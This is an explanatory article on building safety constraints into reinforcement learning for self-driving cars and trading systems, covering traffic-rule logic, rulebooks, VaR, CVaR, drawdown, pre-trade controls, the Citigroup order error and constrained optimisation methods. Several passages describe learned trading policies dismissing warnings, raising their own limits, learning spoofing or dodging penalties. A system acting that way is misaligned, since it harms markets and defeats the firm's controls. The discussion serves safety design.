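The names stand for conditions that are true or false at each moment. "Same_lane" and "in_front" describe where the other car is, and "safe_distance" is true when the gap is larger than required. "Cut_in" is true while the other car occupies more than one lane and is heading into the self-driving car's lane. The rule requires a safe gap to any car ahead in the same lane, unless that car started to cut in during the past three seconds.

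The expression cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) is true only at the instant the manoeuvre begins, when the car is cutting in but was not a moment before. If the formula used cut_in alone, a five-second lane change would extend the exemption to eight seconds.

Three seconds can be enough to restore the required distance with gentle braking. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead, both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the required distance is the 42 metres from the RSS table. If the rear car brakes at 1.1 m/s², it slows to 26.7 metres per second after three seconds. The gap has then grown to 25 metres, and the required distance has fallen to 24 metres because the rear car is slower.

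This rule requires the car to measure the gap and the speeds, detect lane markings and remember the past three seconds. Compliance with other laws is harder to measure because their terms are vague. In a project described in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company formalised 111 German rules for motorway driving. They wrote two versions of each rule, one that reliably detects compliance and one that reliably detects violations. Behaviour that neither version detects is a grey area, and a designer has to decide whether to treat it as safe.

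Specifications also need validation because a precise formula can state the wrong rule. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example G(intersection ⇒ F green), where F means "now or at some later time". This formula requires that whenever a car enters an intersection, the light is eventually green. But every working light eventually turns green, so a car that drives straight through on red satisfies the formula. A better version is G(red ⇒ (¬enter U green)), where U means "until". It requires that whenever the light is red, the car does not enter until the light is green.

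A temporal-logic rule can serve as a training cost, a filter or a test. Zhang and colleagues convert each formula into an automaton, a small program that tracks what has happened so far in the drive. Whenever the car breaks a rule, the automaton issues a cost, which is larger for more important rules. Lin and colleagues use such formulas in a filter, and Maierhofer and colleagues use them to check recorded drives.

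A true-or-false result gives a learning program little guidance, because a gap one centimetre too short counts the same as one 20 metres too short. Some versions of temporal logic therefore produce a number, called robustness, that measures how far the behaviour is from breaking the rule. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses robustness as a constraint for training robots. For the car that was cut off, robustness would be about +1 metre after three seconds of gentle braking.

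*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extends the method beyond motorways to junctions with and without traffic lights.

### When two rules conflict

The more rules a car has, the more often it can't follow all of them. Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy describe a car that comes upon an obstacle too late to stop. If it stays in its lane, it hits the obstacle, and if it swerves, it crosses a double solid line. A program that treats both rules as absolute has no permitted action.

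A rulebook is a list of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible trajectory a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The car compares two trajectories on the most important rule first, and considers a less important rule only if they tie. Because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the car will cross the line to avoid a collision. The scores also keep the violation as small as possible when the car has to break a rule. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

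The order of the rules isn't always obvious. Suppose a parked car partly blocks the lane. The self-driving car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. In the nuTonomy rulebooks, getting stuck is the worst outcome. The car squeezes past if staying in the lane ranks above leaving room, and crosses the boundary if the order is reversed. A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked and let the developer choose. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) prevents this by requiring any two rules to have either the same priority or a definite order.

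The way a car's safety rules are ranked can determine who gets hurt in a collision. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues tested how a car's planning software responded when two simulated vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane, even though the impact would be harder.

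A passenger might prefer the first order and a lawyer the second. Censi and colleagues think that priorities about safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, groups rules into safety, road compliance and passenger comfort. Its priorities vary with the situation and are adjusted to match people's judgements of which trajectory is better. These judgements show what people prefer, which may well be something a court would not accept.

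Applying a rulebook requires every measurement that its rules use, plus a prediction of where each possible trajectory would lead. A rulebook also covers only what someone has written a rule for. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, while Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

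Rulebooks work well for ranking trajectories in a test. A filter or planner can also use them to choose the least bad action. nuTonomy used them this way, without reinforcement learning. They are harder to use as a training penalty, because training usually adds penalties together with fixed weights. If the penalty is 100 for a collision and 1 for crossing a line, a policy will accept a collision to avoid 101 crossings, which a strict order of priority would never allow.

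If a strict order of rules put minimizing the probability of a collision first, the car would stay parked forever, because driving always carries some chance of a collision. Distance rules avoid this because they have a threshold. Once the gap is large enough, the violation score is zero and lower-ranked goals, such as reaching the destination, start to count.

### Comfort and progress

A car could satisfy every distance rule by staying parked, so a specification also has to require it to make progress. Some of these requirements come from the law. Maierhofer and colleagues' formulas forbid stopping on a motorway unless the car is in congestion or the vehicle directly ahead is standing still. They also forbid holding up traffic, defined as driving 15 metres per second or more below the speed the car could be doing. On a stretch without a speed limit, the car must therefore stay above about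 78 kilometres an hour unless a slower vehicle is in the way.

Comfort rules usually limit acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), both of which the car can measure with its own motion sensors. Maierhofer and colleagues classify braking harder than 2 m/s² on an empty road as abrupt, which breaks a rule. The limit doesn't apply when the gap to the vehicle ahead is already too small, so the formula puts safety before comfort. Without that exception, a filter enforcing the comfort limit could block an emergency stop.

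Researchers distinguish safety properties, which forbid something from ever happening, from liveness properties, which require something to happen. Manganaris and colleagues note that every temporal-logic constraint combines the two. Liveness is harder to test. The formula "F destination" requires the car to arrive eventually, but no test drive can show that a parked car has violated it, because the car might still set off later. Adding a deadline, as in F[0, 30 min] destination, lets a test detect a violation if the car has not arrived within 30 minutes.

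In reinforcement learning, designers usually put progress in the reward, but they can also make it a constraint. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists "reach the goal" among its example rules. But if a fallen tree blocks the road, a hard deadline and a hard distance rule leave the car with no permitted action. Censi and colleagues rank comfort and progress goals lowest in their example hierarchy for an autonomous taxi, so the car would wait behind the tree and arrive late.

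## Which limits are placed on a trading system?

A trading system faces three kinds of limits. Portfolio limits restrict what it may hold and how much it may lose, order limits apply to each instruction it sends to the market, and conduct rules forbid it to manipulate prices or disrupt trading. Some of these are much easier to build into reinforcement learning than others. A program can check an order's size immediately, but whether the order counts as manipulation may depend on the reason for placing it.

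### Positions and leverage

A position limit caps how much of one asset the system may hold, for example 10% of the portfolio. A leverage limit caps all positions together, relative to the investor's own money. Gelissen and Yuan (2026), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a bound on gross exposure:

|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_d| ≤ Λ

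Here aᵢ is the value of the position in asset i as a fraction of the investor's wealth, d is the number of assets and Λ is the limit. The formula uses absolute values so that short positions (borrowed shares that the investor has sold and must buy back later) add to the total. An investor with $100,000 who owns $120,000 of some shares and is short $50,000 of others has a gross exposure of 1.7. The net exposure is only 0.7, but the investor can lose money on the owned shares and the short positions at the same time.

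Gelissen and Yuan's program converts the policy's output into an allocation that satisfies the limits, so the policy cannot choose a forbidden one. Price changes can still push leverage above its limit between trades. Suppose an investor with $100,000 borrows another $100,000 and buys $200,000 of shares, for a leverage of 2. If the shares fall by 10% to $180,000, the investor has $80,000 after subtracting the loan, and leverage rises to 2.25. Returning to 2 requires selling $20,000 of shares just after the price dropped.

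### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

A position limit treats $1,000 of government bonds and $1,000 of bitcoin alike, though bitcoin can lose far more in a day. Firms therefore also limit losses directly, usually through value at risk (VaR) or conditional value at risk (CVaR). If L is the loss over a stated period and ε is a small probability, the definitions are:

VaR = the smallest η for which P(L > η) ≤ ε

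CVaR = the minimum over η of: η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / ε

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses both as constraints in reinforcement learning. CVaR is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases.

Suppose the five worst of 100 daily losses are 2.0%, 2.4%, 3.1%, 4.5% and 8.0% of the portfolio, and the sixth worst is 1.8%. With ε at 5%, VaR is 1.8%, because exactly five losses exceed it. Some firms quote the fifth-worst loss instead, 2.0%. The CVaR calculation uses 1.8 for η. The five worst losses exceed η by 0.2, 0.6, 1.3, 2.7 and 6.2, which adds up to 11. The average over all 100 days is 0.11, and dividing by 0.05 gives 2.2. Adding back 1.8 gives a CVaR of 4.0%, the average of the five worst losses.

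If only the worst day changes, VaR does not move:

| Worst daily loss | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

VaR doesn't limit the size of losses beyond its threshold. This matters more for a learning program than for a human trader using VaR, because training searches for whatever earns the most within the limit. Selling insurance against a market crash earns a small fee every day but causes a huge loss on perhaps one day in a hundred. A 5% VaR limit doesn't cap that loss, so a policy with no other constraint may learn to sell as much insurance as it can. As Tangri and Calliess note, a policy that keeps CVaR below some figure also keeps VaR below it, but the reverse isn't true.

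A practical weakness of CVaR is its dependence on very few observations. At ε = 1%, 100 days of data contain only one relevant day. Tangri and Calliess find that the usual estimates for both kinds of constraint become unstable when ε is very small, which is when a designer cares most about rare losses.

### Drawdown

Drawdown measures how far the portfolio has fallen from its highest value so far. With Vₜ for the value at time t and Mₜ for the highest value up to then:

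Dₜ = 1 − Vₜ / Mₜ

A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120 and then to 96 has lost 4% since the start, but its drawdown, the fall from its peak, is 24/120, or 20%. It needs a 25% gain to return to that peak. The maximum drawdown is the largest drawdown over the whole period.

Unlike daily VaR or CVaR, drawdown depends on the order of gains and losses. Suppose a portfolio gains 10% on two days and loses 10% on two others. If gains and losses alternate, starting with a gain, the portfolio goes from 100 to 110, 99, 108.9 and 98, and its maximum drawdown is about 11%. If both gains come first, it rises to 121 before falling to 98, a drawdown of 19%. A risk measure based only on single-day losses has the same value in both cases because the daily losses are identical.

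Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, trained a policy to trade Bitcoin with CVaR as its objective. When tested on later data, the policy had a maximum drawdown of 6.46%. It earned 23.61%, less than the 35.43% from buying and holding Bitcoin, but with about a fifth of the volatility. The experiment measured drawdown but did not limit it, so the method does not guarantee a similar figure in another market.

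A strict drawdown limit can also keep a program from ever trading again. Suppose the limit is 20% and the portfolio above, now at 96, moves entirely into cash. Its value stays at 96 and its peak at 120, so almost any new investment risks breaking the limit. Measuring from the highest value of the past year, rather than the all-time peak, would let the program trade again once the 120 peak is more than a year old.

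### How the Basel rule uses expected shortfall

Banks must hold capital (money from shareholders and retained profits) to absorb losses from their trading. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, once relied on VaR to set this requirement. Its *Internal models approach*, for banks that calculate the requirement with their own models, now uses CVaR, also called expected shortfall.

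The standard sets the confidence level at 97.5%, so expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. In the example of 100 daily losses, that covers the two worst days and half of the third, and the average is (8.0 + 4.5 + 1.55) / 2.5, or about 5.6%. Banks must recalculate expected shortfall every day, but for losses over at least ten days, because selling a large position takes time. The period is 20 days for the share prices of small companies and 120 days for some credit risks. If every risk in a portfolio has a 20-day period, the formula multiplies the ten-day figure by √2, so 5% becomes about 7.1%.

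A model fitted only to data from calm markets would underestimate losses. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to estimate what their current portfolio would lose in its worst 12 months of market conditions, using a history that goes back at least to 2007. Where some of today's prices lack such a history, the bank calculates the stressed loss from a smaller set of risks with long records, then scales it up. If the smaller set gives a loss of 9% under stress and 4% in current conditions, and the full set gives 5% in current conditions, the scaled estimate is 9% × 5/4, or 11.25%.

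Capital requirements let a bank take more risk if it holds more capital, and they set no maximum loss. They therefore work more like a price on risk than a constraint. A bank that trained a trading policy would still have to decide how much of its capital the policy may use, and turn that amount into a limit.

The standard applies only where national law adopts it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan have adopted it, and the EU starts on 1 January 2027, with three years of temporary relief that includes an option to calculate weekly instead of daily. Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) reports that the UK's rules for internal models start a year later and that banks keep their existing permissions until then. US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026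 without a start date.

### Limits on each order

Pre-trade controls check each order before it leaves the firm, so they act as safety filters. They can stop absurd orders that a portfolio limit would not, such as an offer to buy at ten times the market price. They apply to every trading program, whether or not it learns.

In the United States, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule, codified as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject apparent duplicate orders and orders with an inappropriate price or size. The controls must also reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. Knight Capital had no automatic firm-wide threshold.

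The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's trading program cannot loosen its own limits. Another registered broker may take over certain regulatory checks, but not the financial ones. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. It also makes sense for a firm to prevent its own trading policy from changing its limits, because training could otherwise teach the policy to raise its order limit whenever a larger order earned more.

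In Europe, the corresponding text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. The UK kept it after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, publishes the current British version. Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), firms need four checks on every order. The numbers in this table are invented:

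| Control | What it stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range | A bid of $130 for a share that trades at $100, with a collar of 10% |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much | A $5 million order, with a limit of $1 million |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many shares | Two million shares at 10 cents each, worth only $200,000 |
| Maximum message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | 5,000 messages in a second, with a limit of 500 |

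The British text also requires a throttle on repeated executions. After a set number of them, the system must shut down until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Before a firm releases an algorithm, it must also set limits on the algorithm's positions, its orders, and the number of instruments and trading venues it uses. RTS 6 has separate rules for testing the algorithm.

The firm needs a kill function in case these checks fail, so that it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must also know which algorithm and which trader sent each order, so that it can stop a faulty program without stopping everything else. A kill function does not undo completed trades. If the firm stops a program that has bought $10 million of shares but has not yet sold $10 million of similar ones to balance the risk, it is left with the whole unbalanced purchase.

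Neither the American Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 sets a maximum order size. RTS 6 refers to an "uncommonly large" value and Rule 15c3-5 to "appropriate" parameters, so each firm has to choose its own limits. This is reasonable, because a normal order for a large bank could ruin a small fund, but it means a firm can have every required control and still set one at a useless level.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms it reviewed. Exchanges add their own controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers trading venues' controls on orders and their mechanisms for managing volatility.

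### Citigroup's mistaken order

An incident at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May 2022 shows the effect of badly chosen limits. It began with a human error, not with reinforcement learning. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

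The trader then checked the wrong field. It should have shown the basket's value, but a price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A hard block stopped an order, and no trader could override it. A soft block produced a warning that the trader could dismiss. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, records 711 warnings for this basket, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The warnings appeared in a single window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling through them, then clicked "OK" on another window that gave the remaining value as about $196 billion.

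| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The execution algorithm began selling the shares in small pieces over the day, as instructed, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake. The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, a European index had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

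The main hard block applied a $2 billion limit to each company's shares separately, so a basket of 349 companies could reach $698 billion without triggering it. Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion hard block on the whole basket, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. London had only a $100 million warning, which could not calculate the basket's value that morning because of the missing data. Citigroup later added the $4 billion block and cut the limit per company to $250 million, which alone would still have allowed a basket of up to $87 billion.

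A learned policy would handle a dismissible warning no more safely than a tired trader would. If dismissing the warning doesn't reduce the reward, training will favour dismissing it whenever the order looks profitable. The designer has to penalise dismissing the warning, make it a block the policy cannot override, or send the decision to a person. RTS 6 takes the last approach when a firm still wants to submit a blocked order. The exception must be temporary and for a specific trade, and risk staff must verify it and a designated person must approve it.

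Blocking an order can also cause a loss. The PRA describes an earlier case at the same firm, from May 2018, in which a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got one part into the closing auction. With no matching sale, the purchase of two million shares pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning and cost Citigroup $2.7 million. The limit had worked as intended on each order, but the trade was safe only if both orders were stopped or both went through.

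### From limits to costs

Many trading limits translate directly into the costs of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), though some need extra information in the state:

| Limit | What the program needs to know | How to charge a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order size and price | The order and the current price | At each order |
| Position and leverage | Holdings, prices and the investor's wealth | At each step |
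| Message rate | The number of recent messages | At each step, with a counter in the state |
| Drawdown | The highest value so far | At each step, with the peak in the state |
| CVaR of each day's loss | The range of possible losses that day | Once a day, from an estimate |
| VaR or CVaR of the total loss | The loss so far and the final total | At the end, with the loss so far in the state |

A drawdown limit requires the state to include the portfolio's peak value. A portfolio worth 96 has a drawdown of 20% if its peak was 120, and 4% if its peak was 100. Its holdings and the market prices may be the same in both cases, so a policy that doesn't receive the peak as an input cannot respond to how close the portfolio is to the limit. With the peak in the state, the designer can assign a cost of 1 whenever drawdown exceeds, say, 15%.

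A limit on the total loss has the same problem. If a program may lose no more than $50,000 over a month, a trade that risks $10,000 can't break the limit on the first day but can after losses of $45,000. Tangri and Calliess add the accumulated cost to the state so that the policy can distinguish these situations. A VaR limit on the total then becomes an ordinary CMDP constraint, with a cost of 1 at the end of any month in which the loss exceeds the limit. But if this happens in only one month out of a hundred, the cost is 0 in the other 99, so those months give the program no warning.

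A trading system learns more easily from a penalty on each day's risk. Gelissen and Yuan subtract a CVaR term from the reward in every period, so CVaR acts as a penalty rather than a limit. Wu and colleagues apply CVaR at each step to the immediate loss plus the estimated future loss. Neither method measures the CVaR of the total loss.

Suppose a strategy has a 5% chance of losing $10,000 on each of two independent days and otherwise breaks even. With ε at 5%, the VaR for each day is zero, so a daily VaR limit would miss the risk completely. The two-day VaR is $10,000, because the probability of at least one loss is 9.75%. The daily CVaR is $10,000, and both ways of combining the days give $20,000 if future losses are not discounted. That is nearly double the CVaR of the total two-day loss, which is only $10,500 because the strategy rarely loses on both days.

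### Manipulation and disorderly trading

RTS 6 requires that an algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions, whatever its owner intended. The FCA fined Citigroup even though it accepted that the basket was a mistake. A designer can approximate this rule by capping each order at a share of the stock's usual daily volume, and Citigroup's system had a soft block of this kind at 30%. This is imperfect because an order's effect also depends on what other traders are doing, and fewer of them were active on May 2, a public holiday in the UK.

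Intent is harder to put into numbers. Spoofing is a form of manipulation in which a trader places an order that they plan to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a program offers 50,000 shares at $100.05. Other traders see the large offer and lower their prices. The program buys 2,000 shares at $99.95 and cancels its offer. This is spoofing if the offer was meant only to push the price down, but the same sequence of messages may be legal if the offer was a real attempt to sell and was cancelled because of good news about the company.

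A cost for each step cannot separate the two cases, because every order in the sequence is normal individually. Adding the full history to the state doesn't help, since the histories are identical. It's also unclear what "intent" means for a neural network that nobody instructed to deceive. A policy rewarded for buying cheaply gains $100 from this sequence over paying the original price, and training will reinforce the sequence for that reason alone. A more realistic simulator makes this more likely, because the sequence works only if the simulated traders react to the offer.

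The designer could instead penalize large orders that the program cancels soon after it trades in the opposite direction. But firms that continuously quote prices to buyers and sellers have to cancel orders constantly as the market moves, so the penalty would affect them too. If the penalty applies only to cancellations within one second, the policy may learn to cancel after two seconds. Rules based on an order's likely effect on other traders avoid the question of intent, but someone still has to judge what those traders would have believed.

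Firms therefore mostly look for manipulation after the trades. RTS 6 requires an automated system that examines all orders and produces alerts by the next trading day, which staff then investigate. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes similar reviews for potentially manipulative patterns. One firm sees only the orders that pass through it, so the FCA also combines data from many firms. In a case separate from the basket order, the FCA fined the same Citigroup company £12.6 million over its arrangements for detecting market abuse (*Final Notice*, 2022).

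A learned policy makes thousands more decisions before an alert arrives the next day. Developers could penalise confirmed cases of manipulation during training, but they would have few of them, and each would rest on a person's judgement of what the orders were for. They could also look for manipulation before release. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that some firms examined conduct risks more thoroughly in post-trade surveillance than in testing, and told all firms to consider these risks throughout development.

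## How are constraints built into the learning itself, and what do they guarantee?

Once a safety limit is expressed as a cost and a budget, training has to find a policy that keeps the cost within the budget. The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, adds a penalty for cost to the training objective and adjusts the penalty's weight as training goes on. The main alternative, constrained policy optimization, keeps each change to the policy small and estimates its effect on cost beforehand. Both try to make the policy itself safe, without a safety filter.

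### A price on cost

Suppose a car can drive in two styles. The fast style earns a reward of 10 per trip but crashes on one trip in ten, so its expected cost is 0.10 if each crash counts as 1. The slow style earns 8 and never crashes. The safety budget limits expected cost to 0.02 per trip.

A policy that drives fast on a fraction p of trips has an expected reward of 8 + 2p and an expected cost of 0.10p. The cost budget limits p to 0.2, so the best policy drives fast on 20% of trips and has an expected reward of 8.4. This policy satisfies the constraint even though it is dangerous on those trips.

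The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost into one quantity:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Here J is the expected reward, C the expected cost and d the budget. The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. At λ = 10, a fast trip scores 10 − 10 × 0.10 = 9, which beats the slow trip's 8. At λ = 30, it scores 7. The two styles score the same at λ = 20, which is the correct multiplier for this problem. This value is also the rate at which expected reward rises with the budget. Raising the budget by 0.01 would allow another 10% of trips to be fast, which would add 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 to the expected reward.

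Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the algorithm searches for it by alternating two steps:

1. It holds λ constant, collects some trips, and changes the policy to increase J − λC.
2. It measures the average cost Ĉ of those trips and sets λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − d)), where α is a step size.

The penalty weight on safety violations rises while violations exceed the allowed limit and falls while they are below it. The weight cannot go below zero, because a negative weight would reward crashes.

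### Why cost swings around the budget

Take a step size of 60, start with λ at zero, and assume that the policy switches completely to whichever style is worth more. It drives fast for the first five rounds, at five times the budget, while λ climbs from 0 to 24. After that, training repeats this cycle:

| Multiplier | Value of a fast trip | Style chosen | Cost | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
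| 24.0 | 7.60 | Slow | 0 | −1.2 |
| 22.8 | 7.72 | Slow | 0 | −1.2 |
| 21.6 | 7.84 | Slow | 0 | −1.2 |
| 20.4 | 7.96 | Slow | 0 | −1.2 |
| 19.2 | 8.08 | Fast | 0.10 | +4.8 |

The average cost over the cycle equals the budget of 0.02, but no single policy in the cycle has that cost. Engineers who stop training and release the latest policy get either a car that always drives slowly or one that crashes five times as often as the budget allows.

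A neural network changes more gradually than this, but the multiplier still reacts only after the cost has occurred, so it tends to overshoot. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, logged 8,572 rounds of training from 189 runs with a budget of 25. The median gap between cost and budget was 15.2, which means a cost of about 40 or 10. Some variants also respond to how fast the cost is changing, to dampen the swings.

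The theory gives stronger guarantees about the optimal value than about the training process. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that, under mild assumptions, the best Lagrange multiplier gives the same optimal value as the original constrained problem. In the example, L at a multiplier of 20 is 8 + 20 × 0.02 = 8.4. But every mixture of the two styles gives this same value at that multiplier, so nothing pushes the policy towards the 20% mixture.

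Zhang and colleagues analyse the training process, including the noise in each update. They prove that training comes close, on average, to a point where small changes to the policy or the multiplier no longer help. How close it comes depends on several error terms, and the one for the constraint grows with the largest possible gap between a policy's cost and its budget. More training does not shrink that term, so the theorem does not show that the final policy meets its budget.

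### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep the policy's cost within the budget at every update. As Tangri and Calliess describe it, the algorithm collects trips with the current policy and uses them to estimate the reward and cost of slightly different policies. Among the policies whose estimated cost is within the budget, it then picks the one with the highest estimated reward. The estimates are reliable only for policies that resemble the current one, so CPO searches within a trust region, a set of policies whose action probabilities differ little from those of the current policy. If no policy in the region meets the budget, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most.

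Suppose the trust region lets the share of fast trips change by at most five percentage points per update. A car that starts with the slow style moves to 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% fast trips, then stops without exceeding the budget. A car that starts with the fast style goes through 16 over-budget policies before it reaches 20%. CPO's advantage over the Lagrangian method therefore depends heavily on starting from a safe policy.

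The example also assumes perfect estimates. CPO has a worst-case bound on how far the new policy's cost can exceed the budget:

C(new policy) ≤ d + A × √(2δ) × γ / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region and γ is the discount factor for costs. A is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the next action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor that multiplies A is 1,400. Even if A is only 0.001, the bound allows 1.4 crashes per trip above the limit. A trip that ends at the first crash cannot have more than one, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing.

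Lowering γ to 0.9 cuts the permitted excess to about 0.013. But with ten decisions a second, a crash five seconds ahead would then count for only half a percent of its cost. Tangri and Calliess add that the bound leaves out estimation errors. Their experiments do not discount costs, so the formula gives no finite bound for them.

### Limits on rare outcomes

CPO can also limit the probability of a violation by assigning a cost of 1 to each trip that exceeds a threshold. But rare violations provide little data. At a violation rate of 2%, a batch of 1,000 trips contains about 20 violations, and chance alone typically moves that number by four or five. At a rate of one in 10,000, most batches contain none.

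Tangri and Calliess propose a method called Canary, which uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost over all trips. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. For a limit ℓ above the mean:

P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

To guarantee that the probability of exceeding the cost limit is at most 2%, the mean cost must be seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the mean can be at most 65. If costs followed a normal distribution, a mean of about 90 would be enough. The extra caution can be warranted, since in one of the tasks tested, assuming a normal distribution would have understated the actual violation probability by a factor of about two million.

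They compared the methods on three simulated tasks, none of them driving or trading, with a permitted violation probability of 2%. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm, had no safety constraint. Each cell gives the violation rate and the reward over the second half of training:

| Task | PPO | CPO | CPO with a CVaR limit | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a battery limit | 69.4%; 1,321 | 3.0%; 203 | 3.8%; 123 | 0.2%; 81 |
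| Robot avoiding hazards | 51.2%; 69.0 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 1.1%; 4.0 |
| Icy grid | 30.8%; 1.0 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 2.0%; 0.93 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

Canary was the only method below 2% in all three tasks, though it gave up a good deal of reward. Its stability depends on a cost that is rarely zero. Trading losses suit it because a portfolio gains or loses something nearly every day. Collisions are too rare, so the designer of a driving policy would have to assign a cost to something more frequent, such as small gaps between vehicles.

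Lee and colleagues adapt the Lagrangian method to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR). They replace the cost c of each step with η + max(c − η, 0)/ε, where ε is the fraction of cases counted as the worst and η is a number that the algorithm adjusts during training. With ε at 5% and η at 2, a cost of 1 becomes 2, while a cost of 10 becomes 162. For any given η, the CVaR limit is then an ordinary limit on the average of these new costs. The conversion is exact if, for a range of values around the best η, some policy meets the limit with room to spare. However, the limit applies to the cost of individual steps, so many moderate costs could still add up to a large total.

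CVaR can also replace the average in the objective. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this for junctions without traffic lights in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. Their networks predict a range of outcomes for each action, and training favours the action with the best average over the worst cases. Suppose pulling out earns 10 98% of the time and loses 100 otherwise, while waiting always earns 7. Pulling out has the better average, 7.8, but its average over the worst 10% of cases is −12, so the car waits. This makes the policy more cautious without setting a limit on anything. The researchers note that the policy still has no formal safety guarantee, and they add a filter.

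### Traffic rules as costs

Temporal-logic rules are added to training with the same kind of multiplier. In Zhang and colleagues' method, each rule has its own cost, budget and multiplier, and the policy takes the state of each rule's automaton as part of its input.

Converting a rule into a cost with a budget weakens it. "Never enter on red" allows no exceptions, but a cost of 1 per violation with a budget of 0.05 per trip allows the car to run one red light every 20 trips on average.

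### Guarantees in training, at convergence and in simulation

| Method | What holds during training | What holds only at convergence | What holds only in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian limit on average cost | No limit on cost | Average cost within the budget, if training finds the optimum | The average, which depends on the simulated traffic or prices |
| CPO | A bound on the excess after each update, often too loose to help | Average cost within the budget, apart from estimation errors | The cost estimates behind each update |
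| Canary's limit on probability | A similarly loose bound | Violation probability within the limit, if the mean and spread are right | The mean and spread of the cost |
| CVaR limit with a multiplier | No limit on losses | Tail average within the limit | The worst cases, which a simulator may leave out |
| Temporal-logic costs | A charge for each violation, after it happens | Average violations within the budget | Perfect knowledge of facts such as the colour of a light |
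| Penalty or CVaR objective | No limit on losses | The best trade-off for the chosen settings | The size of the simulated gains and losses |

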